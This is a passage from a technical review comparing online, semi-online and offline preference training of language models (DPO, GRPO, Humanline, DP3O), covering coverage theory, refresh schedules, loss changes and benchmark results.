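The theoretical case starts from coverage, or how well the available samples represent the responses a good policy would produce. Suppose an excellent goldfish poem has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the starting model, counting all poems of that quality together. The chance that a group of 24 samples contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^24 = 2.4 per cent

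If training raises the probability to 1 in 20 per sample, the chance of at least one success in 24 samples becomes 1 − 0.95^24, or 71 per cent. The developer would need about 1,230 samples per prompt to get the same chance from the starting model.

A policy can improve this way even though excellent poems are rare at first. Across 10,000 prompts with the same odds, about 237 groups of 24 responses would contain one. Under GRPO, a single success in a group also has a large effect. If it scores 1 and the rest score 0, its advantage is 4.8, compared with −0.2 for each of the others. The policy can apply what it learns from those groups to other prompts, so excellent responses become more common in the next batch. In a fixed dataset from the starting model, they stay as rare as they were at the start, however many times the policy trains on it.

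### What the theory proves

The theorems support sampling from the model being trained, under strong assumptions. Song and colleagues compared DPO with online training against a reward model, using the same preference data for both. They assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule, that true rewards are bounded, that the stored responses come from the reference model, and that each method learns rewards accurately on average over those responses.

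Under these conditions, they proved that DPO has a performance guarantee only with what they call global coverage, which means that no policy it might produce makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. This holds if the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C times the square root of the reward error.

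In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu and colleagues had already constructed a case where DPO favours a response that reward-based training would never produce. Their case relied on large errors in what DPO learns about rewards, but Song and colleagues showed that small errors are enough. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often and never produces a third. The best policy gives the first two 73 and 27 per cent, as in the earlier toy case with β = 1. If DPO's implicit rewards for both are 0.1 too low, the policy gives them 66 and 24 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent goes to the third, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. A loss based on pairs can't detect the error, because the gap between the two rewards is still exactly right.

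Online training avoids this if the reward model's scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising them. Song and colleagues proved that when every score lies between −R′ and R′, the best policy for those scores has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from the reference model. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. The reference model then has to cover only policies within that limit, a condition they call local coverage. The guarantee is never worse than DPO's and can be much better, but it can still be very weak, because a policy with a modest KL divergence may make a rare response far more likely. Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so DPO's theoretical failure appears in them as a very large C rather than an infinite one.

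The proof implies that fresh samples can help even without new labels, because they can be used to measure how far the policy has moved. Song and colleagues therefore built a hybrid called HyPO, which trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and samples unlabelled responses from the current policy to measure the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still fell short of PPO's published results on the task, which suggests that measuring this drift gives only some of the benefit of online training.

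In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied a version of DPO that repeatedly samples a large batch from the current policy, obtains new labels for it and fits the policy to them. They proved that if the batch is large enough, each round brings the policy into a region around the target (the best policy for the KL-penalised objective) where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative.

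Let C now measure how badly the starting model covers the target, let R bound the distance between them, and let ε be the error we will accept. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of labelled pairs needed is

- offline, in the worst case: C / ε²
- online: the larger of R² / ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

For C = 1,000, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,400 online. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs the offline method needs at every level of precision, whereas the online method needs extra pairs mainly in the early rounds.

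The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and labels that reflect them without systematic bias. It also assumes a policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on a fixed list of features, a target that such a policy can represent exactly, and training that finds the lowest possible loss in each round. A large neural network meets none of these three conditions exactly. The offline bound is for a worst case, in which Kim and colleagues chose a difficult starting model.

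Neither theorem fully explains what Tang and colleagues saw. Kim and colleagues' offline bound applies to any method that only has labels for pairs from the starting model, including one that trains a reward model on those pairs and then samples online against it. Tang and colleagues' online policy was trained in much the same way, with a labeller that had learned from the original pairs, so the benefit of new labels can't explain its success. The control of drift that Song and colleagues describe fits better, but Tang and colleagues' online policies performed better even at equal KL divergence.

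Evidence also conflicts on whether training on data from a finished policy can replace the earlier rounds of online training. In Kim and colleagues' algorithm, each round fits the policy afresh, so the final policy depends only on the last batch, and a developer who had that batch at the start could skip the earlier rounds. Tang and colleagues tried something close to this when they trained on pairs from a finished online policy, and it barely worked. They used a different loss and labeller, but the most likely reason is that a real network learns by small steps from where it starts, and pairs of responses that it would almost never write give it little guidance on the first step.

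### Tests from 2026

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues isolates the effect of when the data is generated better than Guo and colleagues' did. A model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two summaries for each Reddit post, and a reward model labelled them. The offline run trained for five passes on this first batch. The online run trained for one pass, then wrote and labelled a new batch, for five rounds in total. Both runs used the same labeller and began with the model's own responses. Over five repetitions, the offline policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-5 mini, stopped improving early and even fell after the first pass, while the online policy's kept rising.

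They found a similar pattern in general chat with Llama 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. The original model won 32.0 per cent of comparisons. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised this to 41.3 per cent, while three successive online rounds produced 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 per cent. Each round was a whole pass through the prompts, which makes these runs semi-online on Lanchantin and colleagues' scale. They are therefore good evidence for refreshing the data, but not for doing so at every step.

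*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, May 2026) separates the effect of which model wrote the responses from the effect of when they were written. The researchers tuned each multilingual model on fixed pairs of its own responses. For each of 20,000 prompts, the model wrote 64 answers and a reward model scored them. The preferred response had the highest score, and the rejected one scored about two standard deviations below the mean. The researchers then repeated the training of EuroLLM-9B, a European model with 9 billion parameters, on responses from the smaller aya-3B.

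On structured tasks such as reading comprehension, training EuroLLM-9B on its own responses in all seven languages together improved it by an average of about 0.4 points. With aya-3B's responses, the gain halved to about 0.2. The effect of switching varied widely. For a model trained only on Italian, a gain of 3.6 points became a loss of 0.5, but in the multilingual version, Danish improved by 1.7 points with aya-3B's responses and only 1.1 with EuroLLM-9B's own. Zhang and colleagues argue that the source of the data matters here, not its quality, but aya-3B has a third as many parameters, so the switch probably changed both.

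The researchers' main method was on-policy but offline, and it outperformed online DPO. On Danish tasks, the offline version of EuroLLM-9B gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. The researchers suspect that the online policy amplified the reward model's biases by training repeatedly on its scores. They used only 16 responses per prompt and describe the result as suggestive. It does show that training a model on data it generated can help even when continually regenerating that data doesn't.

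*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, shows the clearest difference between online and offline training, though in the distant field of protein structure. Kalisz, Simons and colleagues tuned Boltz-2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. They scored each predicted shape of the protein calmodulin by its similarity to the known shape, where 1 is a perfect match and anything above 0.5 counts as the same overall fold. Offline DPO used its whole scoring budget on samples from the original model, while online DPO divided the same budget across rounds and sampled from the updated model each time.

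With 100 scored structures, the online and offline versions performed almost equally. With 1,000, the online version reached an average of 0.71, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Offline DPO therefore did worse than sampling from the original model without further training and keeping the best tenth, which gave about 0.60. Longer training would probably not have helped, because Kalisz and colleagues ran the offline version until it stopped improving, which took almost 22 hours at the largest budget.

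The online version also reset its reference model to the current policy at the start of every round, which let it move further from the original model, so fresh samples may explain only part of the result. The scores were also measured exactly against a known answer, whereas a reward model for poems becomes less reliable as the poems change. Tang and colleagues saw this in their own online runs: the labeller's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the pairs the labeller was trained on.

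### Responses the model never produces

Online training can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes. If an excellent poem has a probability of one in a million instead of one in 1,000, a group of 24 will contain one about once in every 42,000 groups. Most training runs would never sample one, so they couldn't make such poems more common. Kim and colleagues' theoretical result has the same limit. Both the offline and the online method need roughly C samples before they learn anything reliable, and C can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the target.

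A person or a stronger model can fill this gap by writing the missing kind of poem, and supervised fine-tuning on such examples can make it common enough to appear during online training. Kim and colleagues also proved that the dependence on C disappears when half of the samples come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which the developer designs in advance to represent every relevant feature. Two rounds are then enough. Designing that distribution requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and the guarantee so far applies only to their simplified model.

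The limit is less strict when quality can improve gradually. A group with no excellent poem still contains better and worse ones, and reinforcing the better ones may eventually lead the model to produce excellent poems. This depends on the intermediate poems scoring well. If a model has to write several awkward, low-scoring poems in an unfamiliar style before it writes a good one, online training will push it back towards its usual style.

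## The case for refreshing the data only now and then

A policy changes very little from one training step to the next, so training on responses from ten or a hundred steps ago may work nearly as well as training on new ones. If so, replacing the data occasionally gives most of the benefit of online training.

### Training in rounds

Iterative DPO is an earlier form of this approach. The policy trains on a whole dataset of its own labelled responses, then generates the responses for the next dataset. By 2024, several groups had reported that a few rounds of this worked better than offline DPO.

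A theorem from Kim and colleagues suggests why a few rounds could be enough. It covers a variant that learns from differences between reward scores instead of from choices. Under idealised assumptions, and leaving out constants, the policy's error after K rounds is at most the largest of

- the error that comes from the limited size of each batch
- R · η^K
- the reward model's own error

Here R bounds the starting model's distance from the target, and η is between 0 and 1 and can be smaller if the batches are larger. With R = 3 and η = 0.5, the second quantity is 1.5 after one round and 0.09 after five. Each round therefore helps less than the one before, and more rounds cannot remove the reward model's error.

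*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO on a model that turns another model's internal activations into text. The first few rounds brought large gains and the later ones much smaller gains. The output also became more repetitive with each round, so the researchers chose the final model by its validation score instead of using the one from the last round.

In each round, the developer also has to decide whether to update the reference model. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, each round applies the reward again, and after K rounds the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(K·r/β), where π_ref is the original reference. In the toy case with two responses scoring 1 and 0 and β = 1, the better response has a probability of 73 per cent after one round, which is the optimum under the original objective. This rises to 88 per cent after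 two rounds and over 99 per cent after five, so the policy gives the same answer almost every time.

Kim and colleagues saw signs of this in chat with REBEL, which resets its reference every round. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 40.8 to 43.8 per cent over the first three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. When they subtracted the part of the reward that the policy had already absorbed, the win rate peaked at 44.1 per cent in the fifth round.

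### Meta's comparison

Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed their data much more often than iterative DPO does. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it separately for chat and maths.

The chat experiments used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the policy's responses to each message, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. The maths experiments used about 257,000 problems with known answers. A program checked each solution, and each pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect solution, chosen at random. Training skipped problems where the policy's solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

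The researchers varied s, the number of training steps between refreshes, only for DPO. They ran GRPO with a refresh at every step because they thought the theory of using it with older responses was poorly understood.

In the results below, MATH500 is the percentage of maths problems solved. The other two columns are from the models trained on chat. AlpacaEval is the length-corrected win rate, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests. GPT-4o judged both.

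| Training | s | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On MATH500, refreshing the data every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step. The four runs with refreshed data scored within 1.7 points of each other, and the standard error of each score was a little over one point. Those errors reflect variation between sampled solutions, not between repeated training runs, so the order of the four scores means little.

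On AlpacaEval, refreshing every ten steps closed 21.7 points of the 23.4-point gap between offline and online DPO. The Arena-Hard results are less clear because they depend on the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, the same model closed only 4.8 points of a 12.2-point gap, while the model refreshed every five steps almost matched online DPO. With an older judge, GPT-4-1106, the ten-step model scored 59.4 and the online model 60.1. The longer interval may have reduced quality somewhat on difficult requests.

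In the chat runs, even the less frequent schedule had about 150 refreshes in 1,500 steps. Lanchantin and colleagues found s = 100 too unstable with their chat settings, so their study doesn't show that a few refreshes are enough for chat.

They also trained on maths and chat together, using only online DPO. Training on chat alone lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both produced 57.3 on MATH500, close to the maths-only result, and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, slightly better than the chat-only result. They did not test whether occasional refreshes work as well for such mixtures.

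### Stale responses, or too few of them

The large gap between offline DPO and the other chat runs has two possible explanations. The offline responses came from an outdated model, but there may also have been far fewer of them.

Each chat step used 32 prompts, so a run of 1,500 steps went through the 1,000 prompts about 47 times. The online and semi-online policies could produce new responses on every pass, giving up to 48,000 different pairs. If the offline policy used stored pairs, it trained on the same thousand or so about 47 times. Lanchantin and colleagues don't say whether they stored the pairs or kept sampling from the frozen model. They do say that their offline measurements in maths used responses the current policy hadn't generated, which suggests continued sampling but doesn't show what they did for chat.

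They chose each run's best checkpoint by its length-adjusted reward on about 470 other prompts. This would have limited the damage from overfitting, but it couldn't make up for a lack of variety in the training data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise describes iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO as expected when it has more, and more diverse, data.

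This problem affects only the comparison with offline training. The online and semi-online policies were trained on about the same number of new responses, so the study is good evidence that a delay of five or ten steps does little harm on AlpacaEval. It is much weaker evidence that outdated responses caused the 20-point gap between those policies and the offline one.

This objection applies less to the maths runs. With 64 problems per step, one pass through the problems took about 4,000 steps, so they repeated far less often. However, only the refreshed DPO runs updated their reference model. This let the trained model move further from its starting point, which may account for some of the five-point difference.

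All the runs also used the same learning rate, one millionth, which may not have suited offline training. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports separate experiments on mathematical reasoning in which offline DPO scored 58.5 on MATH500 at that rate, 69.4 at five times that rate and 54.8 at ten times that rate. These differences are larger than the gap Meta found between offline and online training in maths, although tuning might help Meta's model less.

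### A test with equal numbers of responses

Separating the two explanations requires an offline run with as many different responses as an online one, all generated by the starting model. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) included such a run for maths in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 4,096 steps with the same total number of responses in every run, and varied only the number of stages in which they generated the responses. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

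| Generation stages | Steps between refreshes | Average score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 512 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 45.7 |

The single-stage run used only responses from the starting model, yet scored just 2.3 points below the best run. Standard GRPO, which refreshed its data 1,024 times, scored 47.3. For this model, a few refreshes were enough, and even responses from the starting model remained useful for thousands of steps. The exact ranking is uncertain because the differences are small and Tian and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they used to compare the runs.

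The result depends on changes to GRPO. With ordinary GRPO, cutting the number of refreshes from 1,024 to four lowered the average score by 4 to 9 points on all five models tested. As the policy moves away from the version that wrote the responses, more and more tokens fall outside the clipping range and stop contributing to learning. Simply widening the range helped at first, but training later collapsed.

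Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with below-average scores. Once the current policy has almost stopped producing some token in such a response, it would hardly ever reach the text that follows, but GRPO keeps lowering the probability of that text. Their version widens the clipping range and drops the whole response as soon as one of its tokens becomes this unlikely. With four refreshes, it matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models. On the fifth, Qwen3-Base-8B, it scored 48.2, compared with 50.3 for standard GRPO. On a coding benchmark, the two methods scored 38.6 and 39.3.

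*Humanline* (2025) confirms that the loss function affects how long old responses remain useful. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ordinary GRPO, sampling every 64 steps gave significantly worse maths results than sampling at every step, even though the total amount of data was the same. A modified loss removed the difference.

### Evidence from chat at larger scale

*Humanline* also covers chat, with a more even comparison than Meta's. Each DPO run used roughly 10,000 pairs. The offline run took them from a fixed dataset, while the refreshed run generated new ones every 32 steps, the interval that worked best. With GPT-4.1 as judge, Llama 3 8B won 18.1 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons after offline DPO and 25.0 per cent after refreshed DPO. For Gemma 2 27B, the rates were 56.6 and 66.5 per cent, although a smaller Gemma model had written the offline pairs.

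The number of pairs can't explain these gains. But the refreshed runs also used a wider variety of prompts and reset the reference model at every refresh, so the gains aren't due to newer responses alone. The gains still support training in rounds as a practical method for models larger than the one Meta tested.

Refreshing the data more often may matter more when it brings new human judgements. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. In what they call offline training, they collect comparisons of the starting model's responses, fit a reward model to them once, and then train the policy on fresh responses scored by the fitted reward model. Their experiments therefore test how often to renew the labels used to fit the reward model.

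In the periodic version, the latest policy wrote the responses for a new set of 25,600 comparisons, and the researchers then retrained both models from scratch on all the data collected. The online version updated both models after every 64 comparisons. Both versions did much better than training on labels for the starting model's responses. Asghari and colleagues state that shorter periods help more, but they tested only one period length. Their online version also took some training pairs from the best and worst of 16 responses and used an adjustment that prevented collapse, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of update frequency.

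### Recipes that refresh data in rounds

Some developers refresh their data over months. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Development started from Llama 3.1 and used data from internal testers and real users. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement in week-long tests. Each generation combined new data with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the tests show that the whole process worked but don't isolate the effect of new preference data. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality.

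Training in rounds lets developers correct faults that the training itself introduces. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method to stop models from siding too readily with the user. The method rebuilds its preference pairs before each update and adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the preferred response. After training, the models sometimes replied as if they were another person in the user's story, and described how their own feelings had been hurt. The researchers fixed this with one more round, in which they labelled replies in an assistant's voice as better than replies in the other person's.

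*Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) cites Meta's results as grounds for using semi-online DPO to design proteins. Its system samples candidates at a higher temperature during training than in evaluation, which makes them more varied, and then trains for several steps on each new set.

Other recipes use a fixed dataset for the whole preference stage. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) samples five responses per conversation from the supervised model, adds responses from other sources and filters the combined set to about 700,000 conversations. It uses offline training for its balance of capability and development speed. *Olmo 3* (2025) runs DPO on fixed pairs and then online reinforcement learning from the resulting model, so the policy has already had preference training when it begins to generate its own data.

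## The case that the loss and the preference model matter more than fresh data

Besides using newer responses, online training often updates the reference model during training, and it usually has a separate model to judge responses. Two papers argue that a developer can get most of the benefit of online training by making such changes on stored data. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh change the loss, drawing on the psychology of how people perceive probability. In DP3O, a method that appeared in September 2026, Zhang, Zhou and Cai use a separate preference model to improve the labels.

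### Prospect theory applied to responses

A gamble that pays $100 with 80 per cent probability and loses $100 otherwise has an average payout of $60, but most people would give it up for much less. Prospect theory explains such choices with two functions. The value function describes how people feel about gains and losses compared with a reference point, and the weighting function describes how they distort probabilities. KTO uses only the value function, and Liu and colleagues add the weighting function.

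People tend to overweight extreme outcomes and underweight ordinary ones. A common formula for this is

Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here a is the true chance of doing at least as well as some outcome, Ω(a) is the perceived chance, and γ is between 0 and 1 for most people. With γ = 0.6, a 1 per cent chance feels like about 6 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance like about 70 per cent.

To apply this to a language model, Liu and colleagues treat log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the log-ratio in the DPO loss, as the outcome, in place of money. They assume that people distort the probabilities of these outcomes as they do with money. If ω is the perceived distribution and Q is the one that the training responses come from, they prove that using Q changes the estimated human utility by at most

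V · √(2 · KL(ω ‖ Q))

where V is the largest size the value function can reach. Training responses should therefore come from a distribution close to the perceived one.

Liu and colleagues argue that this favours online training. The perceived distribution is a distorted version of the current policy's output distribution, so fresh samples roughly match it, while responses from a weaker or stronger model can be much further away. The bound is a theorem, but the argument from it to online training relies on assumed curves for how people perceive a model's responses, not on measurements. If the argument is right, a developer could also use responses from any source and adjust their influence to match human perception.

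### Two changes to the loss

The first change is to keep the reference model close to the policy. Every k steps, the training system calculates the loss, copies the policy's weights into the reference model, and then updates the policy. With k = 1, the reference is always one update behind. The psychological motivation is that people's standards rise as the model improves, so the reference point should move too.

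If the reference is only one update behind the policy, the gap between the log-ratios also stays near zero, so a pair doesn't lose influence during training the way it does in ordinary DPO.

The second change limits each token's probability ratio, π/π_ref, to the range 0.22 to 4.48 before it enters the loss. For example, a token with a probability of 0.01 under the reference model and 0.20 under the policy has a ratio of 20. The limit reduces this to 4.48, and the token stops contributing to the update. In DPO, the token then adds 1.5 to the response's log-ratio instead of 3.0.

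Standard GRPO also uses clipping, but it still raises the probability of a token in a good poem if that token has become much less likely. With Humanline, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.02 is outside the clipping range, so it has no effect on the update in either direction.

### Results on fixed chat data

Liu and colleagues ran their chat comparison of fixed and refreshed data with KTO and GRPO as well as DPO. The reward model ArmoRM labelled both the stored and the fresh responses. The scores below are the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons that Llama3-8B-Instruct won after each kind of training, and "online" means a refresh every 32 steps.

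| Loss and measure | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO, corrected for length | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| KTO, corrected for length | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| GRPO, corrected for length | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| DPO, uncorrected | 16.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| KTO, uncorrected | 14.1 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| GRPO, uncorrected | 12.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

After the length correction, models trained online won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline, and Humanline removed the difference for all three losses. The standard error of a score was about 1.4 points, so a real difference of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

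The scores are less favourable without the correction for answer length. Humanline closed almost 90 per cent of the gap for GRPO, about 60 per cent for DPO and only about 10 per cent for KTO. The KTO model's answers were 19 per cent shorter than those of its online counterpart, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Correcting for this is reasonable, but the claim that the gap vanished depends on it.

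The online GRPO runs were also weaker than they could have been, because Liu and colleagues trained on only two responses per prompt to keep the comparison even. Every advantage was therefore 1 or −1, however far apart the two scores were. So Humanline matched a restricted form of online GRPO, though in less than a sixth of the running time.

Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Without these updates, the results were as poor as those from ordinary offline training. Updating the reference model alone didn't match online training, so clipping was also necessary. Updating the reference model every four steps worked as well as updating it every step, and longer intervals gave steadily worse results.

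The online runs also reset their reference model at each refresh, but this probably doesn't explain all of the original gap. Liu and colleagues reset the reference on offline data after each update instead of before it, and even with the best interval they found, the results were much worse than Humanline's.

### When the stored data is too unlikely

Humanline worked less well on the responses that were least likely under the model before training. Liu and colleagues sorted the stored responses by their average log-probability per token, and training on the lowest quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The averages in that quarter ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, so a typical token had a probability of between 36 and 70 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to more frequent clipping, which leaves fewer tokens for the policy to learn from.

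The same limit appears with a larger model, Gemma2-27B-Instruct. Online DPO had reached 66.5 per cent on this model. Humanline reached 67.5 per cent with stored responses from the related Gemma2-9B-Instruct, but only 56.3 per cent with responses from Llama3-8B-Instruct. The Gemma responses may also have been better, so it is unclear whether their probability or their quality explains the difference. Even with the Gemma responses, Humanline's uncorrected win rate was 61.4 per cent, well below the 74.2 per cent for online training.

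The main tests used favourable data, because a separate copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct had written the stored responses, making them on-policy in the looser sense. But Humanline worked about as well with responses written by Gemma2-9B-Instruct. Trained on those responses with the Humanline version of DPO, the smaller Llama model scored 26.3 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent for ordinary offline training. Responses from another model can therefore be useful if the policy assigns them a high enough probability.

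In maths, Humanline reduced how often the policy had to generate new solutions but didn't eliminate the need for them. The policy refreshed its data every 64 steps, or about 25 times in 1,600 steps. This schedule had made ordinary GRPO worse, but with Humanline the policy solved 59.3 per cent of the MATH500 problems by the end of training, the same as with fully online GRPO, with an uncertainty of 1.9 points. The clipping range was the same as for chat, but the reference model had to be updated less often, every 12 to 24 steps, because updating it at every step made training collapse.

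### Is the psychology right?

The experiments support the two changes much better than they support the psychology behind them. ArmoRM supplied the labels and GPT-4.1 judged the results. No person rated any of the responses, so Liu and colleagues didn't measure how people perceive the probability of a response or whether Humanline increases human utility. They acknowledge that prospect theory may not carry over from money to generated text, and consider it impractical to measure people's biases over so many possible responses.

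The mathematical link between human perception and clipping is also loose. Liu and colleagues derive a rule that keeps or rejects each token at random, with the amount of randomness set by the human constant γ. They then generalise the rule and show that PPO and GRPO's clipping is a limiting case in which the randomness disappears. In that limit, the parameter that started as γ grows without bound, whereas its human range is 0 to 1. The same construction can produce many other clipping ranges, whether or not they resemble human perception.

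Liu and colleagues chose the range of 0.22 to 4.48 because it worked best, not on the basis of a study of people. Its limits are equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale, although their theory allows uneven limits. Four uneven ranges gave DPO win rates between 22.6 and 24.4 per cent, against 24.8 per cent for the chosen range, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The original random rule, which is closer to the theory, did no better than simple clipping and was less stable.

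Maths is an especially awkward case for the theory because a program decides whether the answer is right. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception might still matter because the model reasons in human language, but a purely technical explanation fits at least as well. Tian and colleagues also made old maths solutions more useful by changing how GRPO handles unlikely tokens, without referring to psychology.

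Other developers have adopted similar techniques for technical reasons. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese coding model, describes stabilising training on slightly outdated responses by ignoring tokens whose probability has risen or fallen too much since the response was generated. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh considers this a similar combination of online training and Humanline. The article calls prospect theory one possible explanation for the results. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests a variant that clips each token's ratio to the much narrower range of 0.95 to 1.05 before combining the ratios, but tokens outside the range still influence the update.

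A direct test of the psychological explanation would measure how a group of people misjudge the probabilities of responses, then compare a loss based on those errors with losses that distort probabilities just as strongly in other ways. If the loss based on human errors did no better, the theory would have been a useful source of ideas but would not explain why Humanline works.

### The same labels, a better policy

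In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai take up a puzzle that Tang and colleagues also investigated. Iterative DPO usually produces a better policy than offline DPO, even when it labels new responses with a preference model trained on the same fixed set of pairs and so has no more information about the raters.

The researchers took single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, HH-RLHF, and trained a "golden" reward model based on Mistral-7B. They used this model in place of human raters to relabel the stored pairs and later to evaluate the trained policies, so they knew the true preferences exactly.

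The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The separate preference model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a different third of the prompts and eight generated responses per prompt. It beat offline DPO at both sizes.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai then compared two kinds of preference model. An explicit model has its own output layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. An implicit model is the DPO policy, which scores a response by its implicit reward. The explicit model's predictions were closer to the true preference probabilities, and it was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 newly generated responses.

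The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe the training settings as identical, but in their detailed settings they list a learning rate for the explicit model that is ten times the policy's. Both models trained for a single pass, so the policy had only about 73 updates, from 4,700 prompts in batches of 64. With more training, the implicit model might have judged responses better.

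### Why DPO's implicit judge is weaker

Other experiments also favour explicit models. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that implicit models with 2 to 7 billion parameters consistently did worse than explicit ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on the same chat data, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On new responses from the same dataset, the explicit models identified the preferred response 75.2 per cent of the time and the implicit models 64.6 per cent. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses, the figures were 66.5 and 60.2 per cent.

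Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each model scores text. An explicit model scores the internal representation of a response, which is often similar for sentences with the same meaning. An implicit model adds up the log-ratios of individual tokens. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, making "glad" more likely can make "happy" less likely in the same place. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

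In a simple test, explicit and implicit models were both trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still correct every time, but the implicit models were correct only about 2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This happened because training had raised the probability of the original wording at the expense of its paraphrases.

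An implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which counts against the rival explanation that its job is harder because it must learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation on the task of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, yet it never produced a valid route itself.

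When Razin and colleagues tested the chat-trained models on maths and code, the implicit models were correct more often than the explicit ones, at 72.0 per cent against 62.1 per cent. But iterative DPO usually involves judging new responses to familiar kinds of prompts, which is closer to the paraphrase test, so an explicit model is probably the better choice for it.

An implicit model can also memorise noise more easily than an explicit one. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the implicit model's output layer, which predicts tokens, has about 103 million parameters, while the explicit model's, which produces a single score, has about 2,000. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai assigned the preference labels at random, so that there was no pattern to learn, the implicit model still learned the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model did no better than guessing.

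### Training on soft labels

DP3O, short for Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization, passes the explicit model's judgements to an offline policy. The developer first trains a preference model on the fixed pairs, then uses it to estimate the probability q that the labelled winner really is better. The policy trains on the same pairs with the loss

−[t · log p + (1 − t) · log(1 − p)], where t = α + (1 − α)q

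Here p is the policy's predicted preference, calculated as in DPO, and α is the weight on the original label. With α = 1 the method is ordinary DPO, which treats every label as certain. With α = 0 the policy learns only from the preference model's probabilities.

If two goldfish poems are almost equally good and q = 0.6, the loss with α = 0 and β = 0.1 is lowest when the gap between their log-ratios is about 4. If one poem is clearly better and q = 0.95, the best gap is about 29. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap in both cases, and IPO would push it towards the same value in both.

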